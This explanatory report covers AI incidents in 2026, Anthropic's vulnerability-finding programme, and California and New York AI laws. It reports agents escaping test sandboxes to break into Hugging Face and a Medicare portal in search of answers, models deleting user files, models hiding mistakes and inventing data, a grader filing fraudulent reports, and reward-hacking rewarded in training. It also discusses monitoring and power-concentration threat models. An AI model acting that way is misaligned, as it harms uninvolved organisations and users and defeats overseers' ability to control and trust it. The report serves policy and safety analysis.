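The most serious known case happened in July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well several models could hack with their usual refusals reduced. Agents running on the models got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-hosting site, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of the site's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

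Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a check triggered by release would not have covered it. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had just gone on general sale, played a smaller part. They copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security team got its first alert on 19 July, linked it to the intrusion the next day, and disclosed this publicly on 21 July. A week later, the company updated its original statement, OpenAI (2026), to add that the agents had used four accounts on four other services.

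The table below compares this case with others that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed.

| Incident in 2026 | Model | Known harm | Who noticed first | Time to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, from 10 July | Mainly a research model never meant for release | Servers compromised, some private data taken | Hugging Face | 11 days until OpenAI identified itself |
| Australian Medicare portal, 19 June | Internal OpenAI agent | Non-public files read | OpenAI, by 12 August | 83 days to the agency, 97 to the public |
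| Hospital-bed statistics, June | Internal OpenAI model | 24 years of data taken from a government site | OpenAI | About four months to the public |
| Cryptocurrency wallet, 26 June | A GPT-5.6 Sol model in testing | A payment with someone else's money | OpenAI, in September | Nearly four months to the public |
| Three organisations, from April | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model | Unauthorised access, no lasting harm found | Anthropic, in late July | Three to four months for the earliest |

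*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the hospital and wallet cases come from a page on which OpenAI had published 19 incidents by 16 October. Most of the incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. It rated the hospital case "critical", along with one in which a model looking up public data went on to change live systems. In both the hospital and wallet cases, the model's written reasoning included the question of whether the action was ethical, and the model then took the action.

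Some cases on the page don't involve a break-in. OpenAI set up a voluntary reporting scheme in September, and its first six reports included cases of models that hid mistakes and made up data, according to *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026).

The fullest account of a delay in finding and reporting a breach comes from emails that the Australian government tabled in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct how an agent assigned to research medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, during a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. It took another 29 days to tell the responsible agency, Services Australia, when it emailed an inbox for public tip-offs. Staff there did not see the email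 for a day and a half, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public about the Medicare breach on 24 September and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems might also have been affected.

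In another case, outsiders discovered an incident that OpenAI had not disclosed. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. They published their report on 4 September. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune.

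Anthropic was much quicker once it looked. It began searching its records after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, and by 30 July it had notified three organisations and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. But the earliest incident happened in April, as Willison (2026) points out, and two of the three organisations had not noticed anything. If OpenAI had kept quiet about Hugging Face, those two might still not know. A later search of about 481 million transcripts turned up a fourth incident, which Anthropic announced in September (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*).

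In Anthropic's cases, the company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were live and kept attacking, while Mythos 5 reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. CyberScoop reports that the newest of the three, an unreleased research model, stopped. The model with the fewest users therefore behaved best, though the sample is small.

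Disclosure has become faster. The most recent case on OpenAI's page happened on 6 October and was public within ten days. The improvement applies only to incidents a company finds, and all the figures come from the companies or from victims who happened to notice.

### Safeguards that only customers had

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident includes an unusually direct comparison of internal and public safeguards. After the incident, the company built a test of how often a model would compromise computer systems during the same hacking exercises. Adding the standing instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get could reduce that rate by a factor of more than 100.

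This was only one kind of test, run after the event, and the ratio may be quite different for ordinary office work. But the result is consistent with the other cases. The agent in the Medicare breach also lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. Anthropic wrote in its September review that the safeguards on its products would have added "a layer of defense these incidents lacked".

Some of these safeguards have to be off when a company or an outside evaluator tests how well a model hacks. OpenAI has disclosed separate incidents in which its models reached the public internet during third-party tests with reduced safeguards.

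A company can monitor a dangerous test without interfering with it. OpenAI already monitored most of its staff's use of coding agents and many training runs, but not the evaluations that led to agents breaking into Hugging Face. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

An internal team had already seen in late May that an agent was exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel and that agents were reaching the internet. But the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand how far this had gone, and testing resumed after repairs. A monitor would have helped only if someone had had the authority to act on its warning. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

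### Evidence about successors

Keeping a model inside the company does not stop it from influencing later models. The Hugging Face investigation found that during a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly looked for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and training rewarded some of this behavior. OpenAI thinks this may have made the research model more likely to do the same in July.

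Companies use AI models to grade other models' work in training, which is another way a model can cause harm without being released. In the hospital case, the automated grader marked some answers correct despite how the model had obtained them. According to Forlini, Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio argues that when a grader misses cheating and rewards it, the model becomes more likely to cheat again. In the October case, a grader itself tried to submit fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

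One model can also benefit from another's misbehaviour without any training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an internal model from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI has since released. The internal model found access material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to gain administrator rights.

This shows that ordinary cheating can survive training, and that the graders meant to catch it sometimes reward it. Customer access would have made little difference to either problem. None of this is evidence that a model deliberately planted a flaw in its successor, which is what Stix and colleagues fear most.

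### What a sandbox test can measure

Newer models do better in at least one test of this behaviour. Anthropic put its models in a sandbox with gaps and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's November article *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

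The figures are best for comparing models in the same scenarios, and the thirteenfold fall between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 is too large to dismiss as noise. They are a poor estimate of how often a model would leave its sandbox during ordinary work. The scenarios included deliberate gaps in the sandbox, which raises the rate, but models may also behave better when they suspect a test, which could lower it.

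The rate of real incidents depends on how often a model has an opportunity to cause one, as well as on how often it takes that opportunity. In Anthropic's review of its own tests, only six of 141,006 runs reached real organisations, or about one in 23,500. Most runs probably never had the opportunity, so the low rate doesn't mean the models would rarely take it.

Even a 3.1% failure rate could be too high for a company that runs many agents. If each attempt failed independently at that rate, the chance of at least one failure would be 50% in 22 attempts and 96% in 100. But the failures might all come from one type of task that the company could avoid or fix. An outsider can't tell which is the case from an average over scenarios, so a list of the failed scenarios would be more useful than the percentage.

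The results also have little to do with who could use each model. In June the public got access to Fable 5, a restricted version of the model that did worst in this test, months before Anthropic had a model that did well.

In a simulated repeat of one July incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5, but still at rates that Anthropic found concerning. They did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

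### Harm from released models

Released models also cause unintended harm. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol deleted some users' files and whole databases without their consent, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). That same month, agents using Sol inside OpenAI copied private data from Hugging Face. The people who lost files had chosen to use the model and could see the damage, while Hugging Face and Services Australia were not customers in the incidents that affected them and had no reason to expect an OpenAI agent to access their systems.

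Releasing a model makes the largest difference to the risk of deliberate misuse. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described how a group had used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic linked the group to the Chinese state. It noticed the activity because the requests passed through its servers, and it closed the accounts.

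The numbers of public and internal incidents don't show which setting is safer. Companies find public misuse only when their filters catch it, and two companies found most of this year's internal cases by going back through their records. Nobody has published the number of runs in each setting, the permissions the agents had, and the harm per run. Without those figures, the documented cases can show that a kind of harm happens but not how common it is.

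Neither the espionage campaign nor the Hugging Face intrusion killed anyone. But if a public model could reliably help a stranger make a pathogen, a single use might cause deaths that no later fix could undo. Preventing one such use could outweigh dozens of incidents like those on OpenAI's page.

### When keeping a model inside helps

Keeping a model internal makes the most sense when it does what its developers want but has a skill that would be disastrous in the wrong hands. Limiting access then removes most of the danger, provided the company protects the weights and monitors its own staff. Patel's claim that a model unfit for release is also unfit for building a successor is weakest in this case.

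When a model ignores its instructions, the harm it can do depends more on its permissions and monitoring than on how many people use it. The research model behind the Hugging Face intrusion had no customers, yet it harmed another company. Companies would probably have prevented more of this year's incidents by applying their customer safeguards to internal agents, except in tests that require removing those safeguards, than by withholding any model from sale.

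A company that never released its best models would have less reason to build those safeguards. OpenAI developed its customer setup for products, and learned only after an embarrassing accident that its own research had needed similar protection. Without a product to protect, a company would have to find the money and staff for this work elsewhere, and executives might prefer to use them for the next model. Several employees already told Mills they feared that profits would take priority over safety.

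A company that keeps a model internal also learns less about how it fails. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), written for OpenAI, says that some failures appear only in the full range of real use, however much a company tests the model first. Potential victims would also have fewer tools to defend themselves if they couldn't use the model. Hugging Face first used its own open-source models to investigate the July attack, and OpenAI admitted it to its trusted access programme for cybersecurity only afterwards.

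OpenAI responded to the intrusion by switching off its research model, encrypting it and blocking researchers from using it, even for internal work. It also paused training of Astra for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold, and Altman said that its unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to an interview that thezvi quotes.

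## Who gains from early access and who is left out

Hugging Face joined OpenAI's trusted access programme only after the July break-in. Most of the evidence on whether earlier access helps defenders comes from Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

### What the partners found and fixed

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws were rated high or critical severity. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey.

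Outsiders can't make a similar count of the partners' repairs. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own software without announcing what they found. A few partners have reported results, which Anthropic collected in May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Palo Alto Networks put out a release with more than five times as many patches as usual. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them severe, but Anthropic's update doesn't give the number repaired.

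These partners own the code they scan and pay people to repair it, which may matter more than having the newest model. In three weeks, business customers of Claude Security patched over 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. Anthropic said they were fast largely because they were fixing their own code.

### Open-source software

Outsiders can follow the results better in open-source software, where Anthropic reports flaws to the maintainers and publishes running totals. The May figures below come from Anthropic's update and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026). The November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

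| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not yet patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the backlog of unpatched flaws tripled. Over those five months, Anthropic sent about 149 reports a week, and maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

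This probably overstates how many real flaws are waiting for a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside check, often because the maintainers had asked for that, and some of those reports will be wrong. Many are also recent. On the other hand, a patch counts as soon as a maintainer releases it, but it protects users only once they install it.

By November, six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws, only about a sixth of what the model found, and confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed. That is a good result for the model, but "confirmed" includes flaws that someone else had already reported and ones that the maintainer may decide not to fix. The severity of the flaws is less certain. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude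 put 91.5% in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there.

Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, and has become the project's most persistent critic. In November he reported a count of only 217 fixes in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The trade press repeated the figure, including in Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Cornelißen traced the difference between 217 and 629 to two of Anthropic's own records. The 217 are entries marked "fixed" in a detailed ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a patch, whether or not the maintainer replied to Anthropic.

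The larger number, the dashboard's count of patches, is the better measure of repairs. It also changes VulnCheck's most damaging finding, that Anthropic had recorded just 15 more fixes since early September while adding nearly 12,000 possible flaws. The dashboard's count rose from 421 to 629 in about the same period, so maintainers were patching slightly faster than before, though still far too slowly to keep up.

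VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic, and concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. But a successful head start would also result in few attacks, because the aim is to fix flaws before anyone exploits them. We would need to know how often attackers exploit similar flaws that Anthropic did not find to tell which explanation is right.

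### What maintainers say

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received five "confirmed" findings from Mythos in May. After hours of checking, his team was left with one low-severity flaw. Of a later batch of 34 published reports, curl decided 19 were not security flaws, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues, because of what it calls an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

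Other maintainers had asked Anthropic in the spring to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Severe flaws took two weeks to patch on average. A volunteer who gets several reports of severe flaws at once has to leave most of the flaws unpatched and keep them secret in the meantime.

Checking findings more carefully before reporting them might help. Cornelißen's team, which also uses AI to search open-source software, checks each finding and attaches evidence that a maintainer can follow. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. It averages eight reports per project, about the same as Anthropic, so the number of reports alone doesn't explain the difference in fix rates. But the team's sample is tiny, and maintainers have had less time to patch many of the flaws Anthropic reported.

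Companies can also supply the labour to repair flaws. Red Hat, a software company owned by IBM, repaired 400 flaws in open-source software through a project called Lightwell, according to *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, October 2026).

### How long the head start lasted

OpenAI had a comparable model on sale within 23 days of Anthropic announcing Mythos Preview. Willison (2026) noted on 30 April that UK AISI had found GPT-5.5 about as good as Mythos at security work, and that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was generally available. On the institute's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4%, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4 (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). GPT-5.5 was also the second model, after Mythos, to complete a simulated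 attack on a company's network, although the network had no active defences (The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*).

Ordinary customers may not have been able to use all of that ability, because OpenAI kept a separate version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for vetted defenders (The Hacker News, 2026). Anthropic regained a lead on one measure when Mythos became the first model to complete all of the institute's attack simulations (The Decoder, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*). Still, OpenAI had come close by June, when Anthropic estimated that its rivals would need six to twelve months to catch up.

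Experts disagree about whether Mythos was ever far ahead. The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests and put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models "just not true" (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). He also pointed to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more help from its user (Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*).

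Epoch and Schneier could both be right, because Epoch's tests mainly measure whether a model can write an exploit, while Schneier was writing about finding flaws. Anthropic said in May that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. If so, keeping Mythos from the public held back attackers, who need exploits, more than it held back the defenders who were left out. Mozilla's tenfold increase is the best evidence that those defenders lost something too, though its engineers may also have searched harder the second time.

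Open-weight models were further behind. In July, in its first public analysis of the gap, UK AISI found that the best open model for cyberattacks, GLM-5.2, trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The Decoder reported that open models were also much cheaper to run and that users could easily get around their safeguards.

If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open model would match it between August and November 2026. It could take longer, because Mythos was an unusually large jump and GLM-5.2 had only caught up with the models before it. Either way, the head start looks short for the work it was meant to allow. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic gives maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Seven months after Glasswing began, maintainers had patched one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

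### Small maintainers, hospitals and foreign users

Anthropic has done the most for open-source maintainers. It created a $35 million fund of credits for them after providing an earlier $4 million, according to SecurityWeek. By comparison, Glasswing's partners, which include some of the world's richest companies, could get up to $100 million. The fund for maintainers pays for patching widely used projects, for automation that other projects can copy, and for designs that rule out whole classes of attack (TNW (2026)), but maintainers say what they lack is time. Anthropic also works with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project that helps maintainers sort through bug reports.

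In October, Anthropic offered to scan important open-source projects regularly for free. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company had found more possible flaws than its reviewers could check, so projects that join receive reports that no human has reviewed. The terms in Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* favour established projects with many users and describe the service as suitable for those "already able to keep up" with reports of severe flaws. This is sensible because unreviewed reports would only add to an overloaded team's work, but it also means that the projects with the fewest people, which may have the most unrepaired flaws, benefit least.

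European maintainers had another deadline because the EU's Cyber Resilience Act began to require vulnerability reports on 11 September, three weeks after Anthropic announced the fund.

Small hospitals and local utilities mostly run software they didn't write, so even an excellent scanner would find flaws they couldn't repair. But many of the organisations that joined Glasswing in June supply software to others, so a rural hospital can benefit without having access to the model, provided its supplier issues a patch and the hospital installs it.

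Executive Order 14409 tells CISA to help such operators get security tools, but many of them might benefit more from help with basic precautions. In May, Anthropic advised installing patches faster, using stricter default settings, requiring a second form of identification at login and keeping detailed logs. These measures protect a network even when a particular patch arrives late, and they all require staff but not a frontier model.

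Foreign organisations got less access than US ones, and their access was less certain. Ten days after Glasswing's June expansion, the export-control directive cut foreign nationals off from Mythos 5, and Mythos 5.1 later went to US organisations first. A European hospital supplier could meet all of Anthropic's conditions and still lose access because of a US government decision.

Independent researchers can apply only for the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of special access. Anthropic tested what each tier allows by running Opus 5.5 on 50 cyberattack tasks. With no special access, the safeguards stopped every task at the first prompt. In the lowest tier they stopped 46. In the middle tier they stopped none, and the model completed 34, as many as it did with no safeguards. The lowest tier is meant for defence, so it should block most attacks, but a skilled individual who does authorised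 security testing for a living gets little more from it than the public does.

### What early access is worth to a company

Several of Glasswing's launch partners have other ties to Anthropic. Amazon and Google have invested in the company and rent it computing power. Google and Microsoft sell AI products that compete with Claude. Nvidia, another partner, makes chips that Anthropic needs for its models.

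Amazon, Google and Microsoft run much of the world's computing, so anyone trying to protect the most people would have started with them. Nothing published suggests that Anthropic chose them for their investments. Still, companies with money in Anthropic and influence over it were among the first to get its best model, while their smaller competitors waited. A cloud provider that repairs its systems first can advertise better security, and an investor that sees a model early can judge what its shares in the developer are worth.

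Access is most valuable to companies that sell security. The French company Escape, which builds tools that attack a customer's systems to find weaknesses, describes this restricted kind of work as "the whole platform". Such a company needs approval to build on the leading models at all. Cycode, another security company, announced that it had joined Anthropic's verification programme, and the trade press reported in August that ArmorCode had been admitted (Lagonsin (2026), in *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*).

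None of the three has published figures on what it earned from access, but security companies kept lobbying for Mythos Preview into June, weeks after GPT-5.5 went on general sale. Either GPT-5.5's safeguards blocked work they needed to do, or they also wanted customers to see them on Anthropic's list.

Early access gives CrowdStrike and Cisco less of an advantage now that their competitors can apply for the same kind of access, though those competitors start six months later.

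### The argument about power

A lead in security software is a small example of a bigger worry, that AI could give one company an advantage no other could match. Stix and colleagues made this argument in 2025, writing for Apollo Research, and call the dynamic "winner takes all". AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a company whose models can do their work can keep pulling further ahead.

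The company would then have a reason to sell less, and if it stopped releasing its best models, outsiders would have little idea how strong they had become. Stix and colleagues fear that a company could gather economic and political power this way without anyone noticing, until it could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or all at once.

A government with the only copy of a strong hacking model could also break into other countries' systems, and it could grant or refuse access to win concessions. The United States briefly refused British testers access this autumn.

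Sceptics reply that leads in AI don't last. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that open models are already extremely useful for cyberattacks, so it is too late to reserve such abilities for well-meaning users. It interprets a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as supporting this point. On this view, defenders should prepare for everyone to have strong models, and competition will help spread them because a company that withholds its best model loses customers to one that doesn't.

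Events in 2026 mostly support the sceptics' view that a lead is short-lived. OpenAI matched Mythos Preview within weeks, and open models were getting closer to the frontier. Other people, many presumably using other models, also found some of the flaws on Anthropic's list. By November, Anthropic had marked more than 1,650 entries as duplicates, and maintainers had patched at least 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them.

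But a short lead can still be very valuable. In about six weeks, Anthropic and some fifty partners found more than 10,000 severe flaws and set out to repair them. A company or spy agency that wanted to exploit the flaws could have kept them secret. Most would have remained usable even after rivals caught up, until someone else found and patched them. Because maintainers patch so slowly, that could take months or years. The advantage from early access could therefore last much longer than the three-week gap between Mythos and GPT-5.5.

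A lead that stays the same in months may also become a larger gap in ability if models improve faster. UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. There is still no sign that any company has left all the others behind, the outcome Apollo's argument predicts. Nor has anyone shown that a company used an unreleased model to gain political power.

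Some companies that benefited from early access also worry about dependence on a few providers. In July, Microsoft led an open letter in favour of open weights that 235 companies signed, including Nvidia, Amazon and later OpenAI. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes its warning that relying on a few closed models would "leave critical technology in the hands of a few providers". The signatories have commercial reasons to say so, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the machines. Anthropic did not sign. It replied that it had never asked for a ban on open weights, but that strong models could help attackers and authoritarian governments.

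Open weights would make it harder for one company to hold an advantage, and they would give a hospital supplier in Europe a model that the US government couldn't switch off. They would also immediately end the head start that defenders get from early access. The two sides of this dispute are weighing different dangers. Spreading strong models widely reduces the danger of concentrated control but increases the danger of attacks.

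The evidence for short leads is limited to models that outsiders can test. UK AISI tested both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, so it could report that GPT-5.5 had caught up. Nobody outside a company could make that comparison for a model that never leaves it. If one company began to build a larger lead internally, public tests would still show little difference between the models on sale. To notice in time, a regulator would need regular results from the companies' best internal models on the same tests that outsiders give to the public ones.

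## What laws and company policies require before release

No American law requires companies to regularly give a regulator test results from their best internal models, and European law may not either. Most rules on frontier AI start to apply when a company lets somebody else use a model. Kwon and Casper compared American and European rules in January 2026 and found gaps in scope, timing and information. A rule may not clearly cover internal use, a company may assess a model once and then keep changing it, and a regulator can't ask about a model it doesn't know exists.

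### California's SB 53

California's *SB 53* (2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier models", general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its duties fall on large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, so the report can be due long before general release. If Claude Mythos Preview was above the computing threshold, Anthropic deployed it in this sense in April, when its first partners got access. Sharing a model mainly so that others can develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, so a company can give METR a model to evaluate without publishing a report. A company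 that wanted to delay its report might therefore describe its early customers as evaluators.

Other provisions require a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The framework must also cover how the developer secures unreleased weights and how it reviews risks when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable danger that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident has to involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control.

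Of the laws they studied, Kwon and Casper consider California's and New York's the most explicit about internal use, but neither law defines "extensively". The word could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. A company whose fifty best engineers wrote all their training code with a model could argue that use by fifty people is not extensive.

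A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Kwon and Casper describe these summaries as quarterly, but a company may choose "another reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing. The company's own framework largely determines whether it has to assess a particular model. As Charnock and colleagues point out, the law doesn't specify what information about internal models the summaries must include, so one summary might cover several models without naming any.

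The public never sees these summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law. The office sees only the company's account, because SB 53 gives it no power to inspect the company or demand the test data. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as letting companies manage the risks and empowering government to verify their claims. For internal models, the law's text better supports Kwon and Casper's finding that it has no independent verification mechanism.

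SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years. Only the state attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. That maximum penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large.

Employees may be the state's best source of information. The law protects those who report serious dangers, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. But these protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed this group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer who saw a model tamper with training code would probably fall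 outside it and have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### The first year in California

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the most serious AI incident in the first year of SB 53, California's AI safety law. The state said the intrusion did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

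The definition of a critical safety incident helps explain why. Stealing a model's weights or losing control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury, and nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face intrusion. Other harm counts only if it comes from one of the law's catastrophic risks. A model's deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count only if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke it.

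A company has 15 days after discovering a qualifying incident to report it, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. OpenAI took weeks to find the Medicare breach, so a shorter deadline would have made little difference.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Three weeks later a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its latest models without publishing the risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This matters legally because SB 53 penalises a company that doesn't follow its own framework. The attorney general does not appear to have brought a case.

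A bigger problem with the law's scope is that it can miss models that advance the frontier. On 4 December, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Another commenter there noted that Mythos and Fable may still be above the law's threshold. But Anthropic owes California no transparency report on a model below it, and no summary of the risks from using it internally, however capable the model is.

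Anthropic publishes system cards anyway. But as training becomes more efficient, more strong models will probably fall below the threshold, including some from companies that publish less. California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether to change the definition, and the Legislature would then decide.

Two new California laws may soon make it possible to check AI companies' claims independently, which Kwon and Casper found nobody could do. Governor Gavin Newsom has signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 813's organisations as "super-auditors" that can judge whether a model exceeds the legal minimum. Neither law seems to require frontier developers to hire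 an assessor or auditor, since Newsom's advisers were still recommending mandatory testing in November.

Those recommendations came from an order that Newsom issued in September after the rogue AI incidents. The order revived parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the state would set minimum standards, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and widen incident reporting. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of models that design their own successors. Testing during training would cover models that no outsider has used. None of these proposals is law yet.

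### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, after legislators brought it closer to California's law (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

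According to Kwon and Casper, the two laws are nearly identical on internal use. Large developers in New York will also have to publish a framework and send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments, which the state will have the same difficulty checking.

New York's act also differs from California's in useful ways. A large developer must file a statement with the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two years. The state therefore knows which companies to regulate, but not which models they have. California has to identify the companies itself. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California. However, Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protections in New York's act. The act also applies only to models that companies develop,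 deploy or operate at least partly in New York, so a Californian company might keep an internal model exempt by not letting its New York staff use it.

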